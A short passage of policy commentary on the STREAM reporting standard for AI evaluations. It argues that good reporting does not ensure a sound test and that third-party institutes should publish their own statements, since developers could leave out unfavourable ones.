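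STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A developer could follow it perfectly while describing a badly designed test, although the description would make the flaws easier to find. If a third-party institute confirms only that it has read the missing details, readers still don't know whether those details support the conclusion. And because the institute's statement appears in the developer's report, the developer could leave it out if it disliked it. The institute should therefore be free to publish the statement itself.
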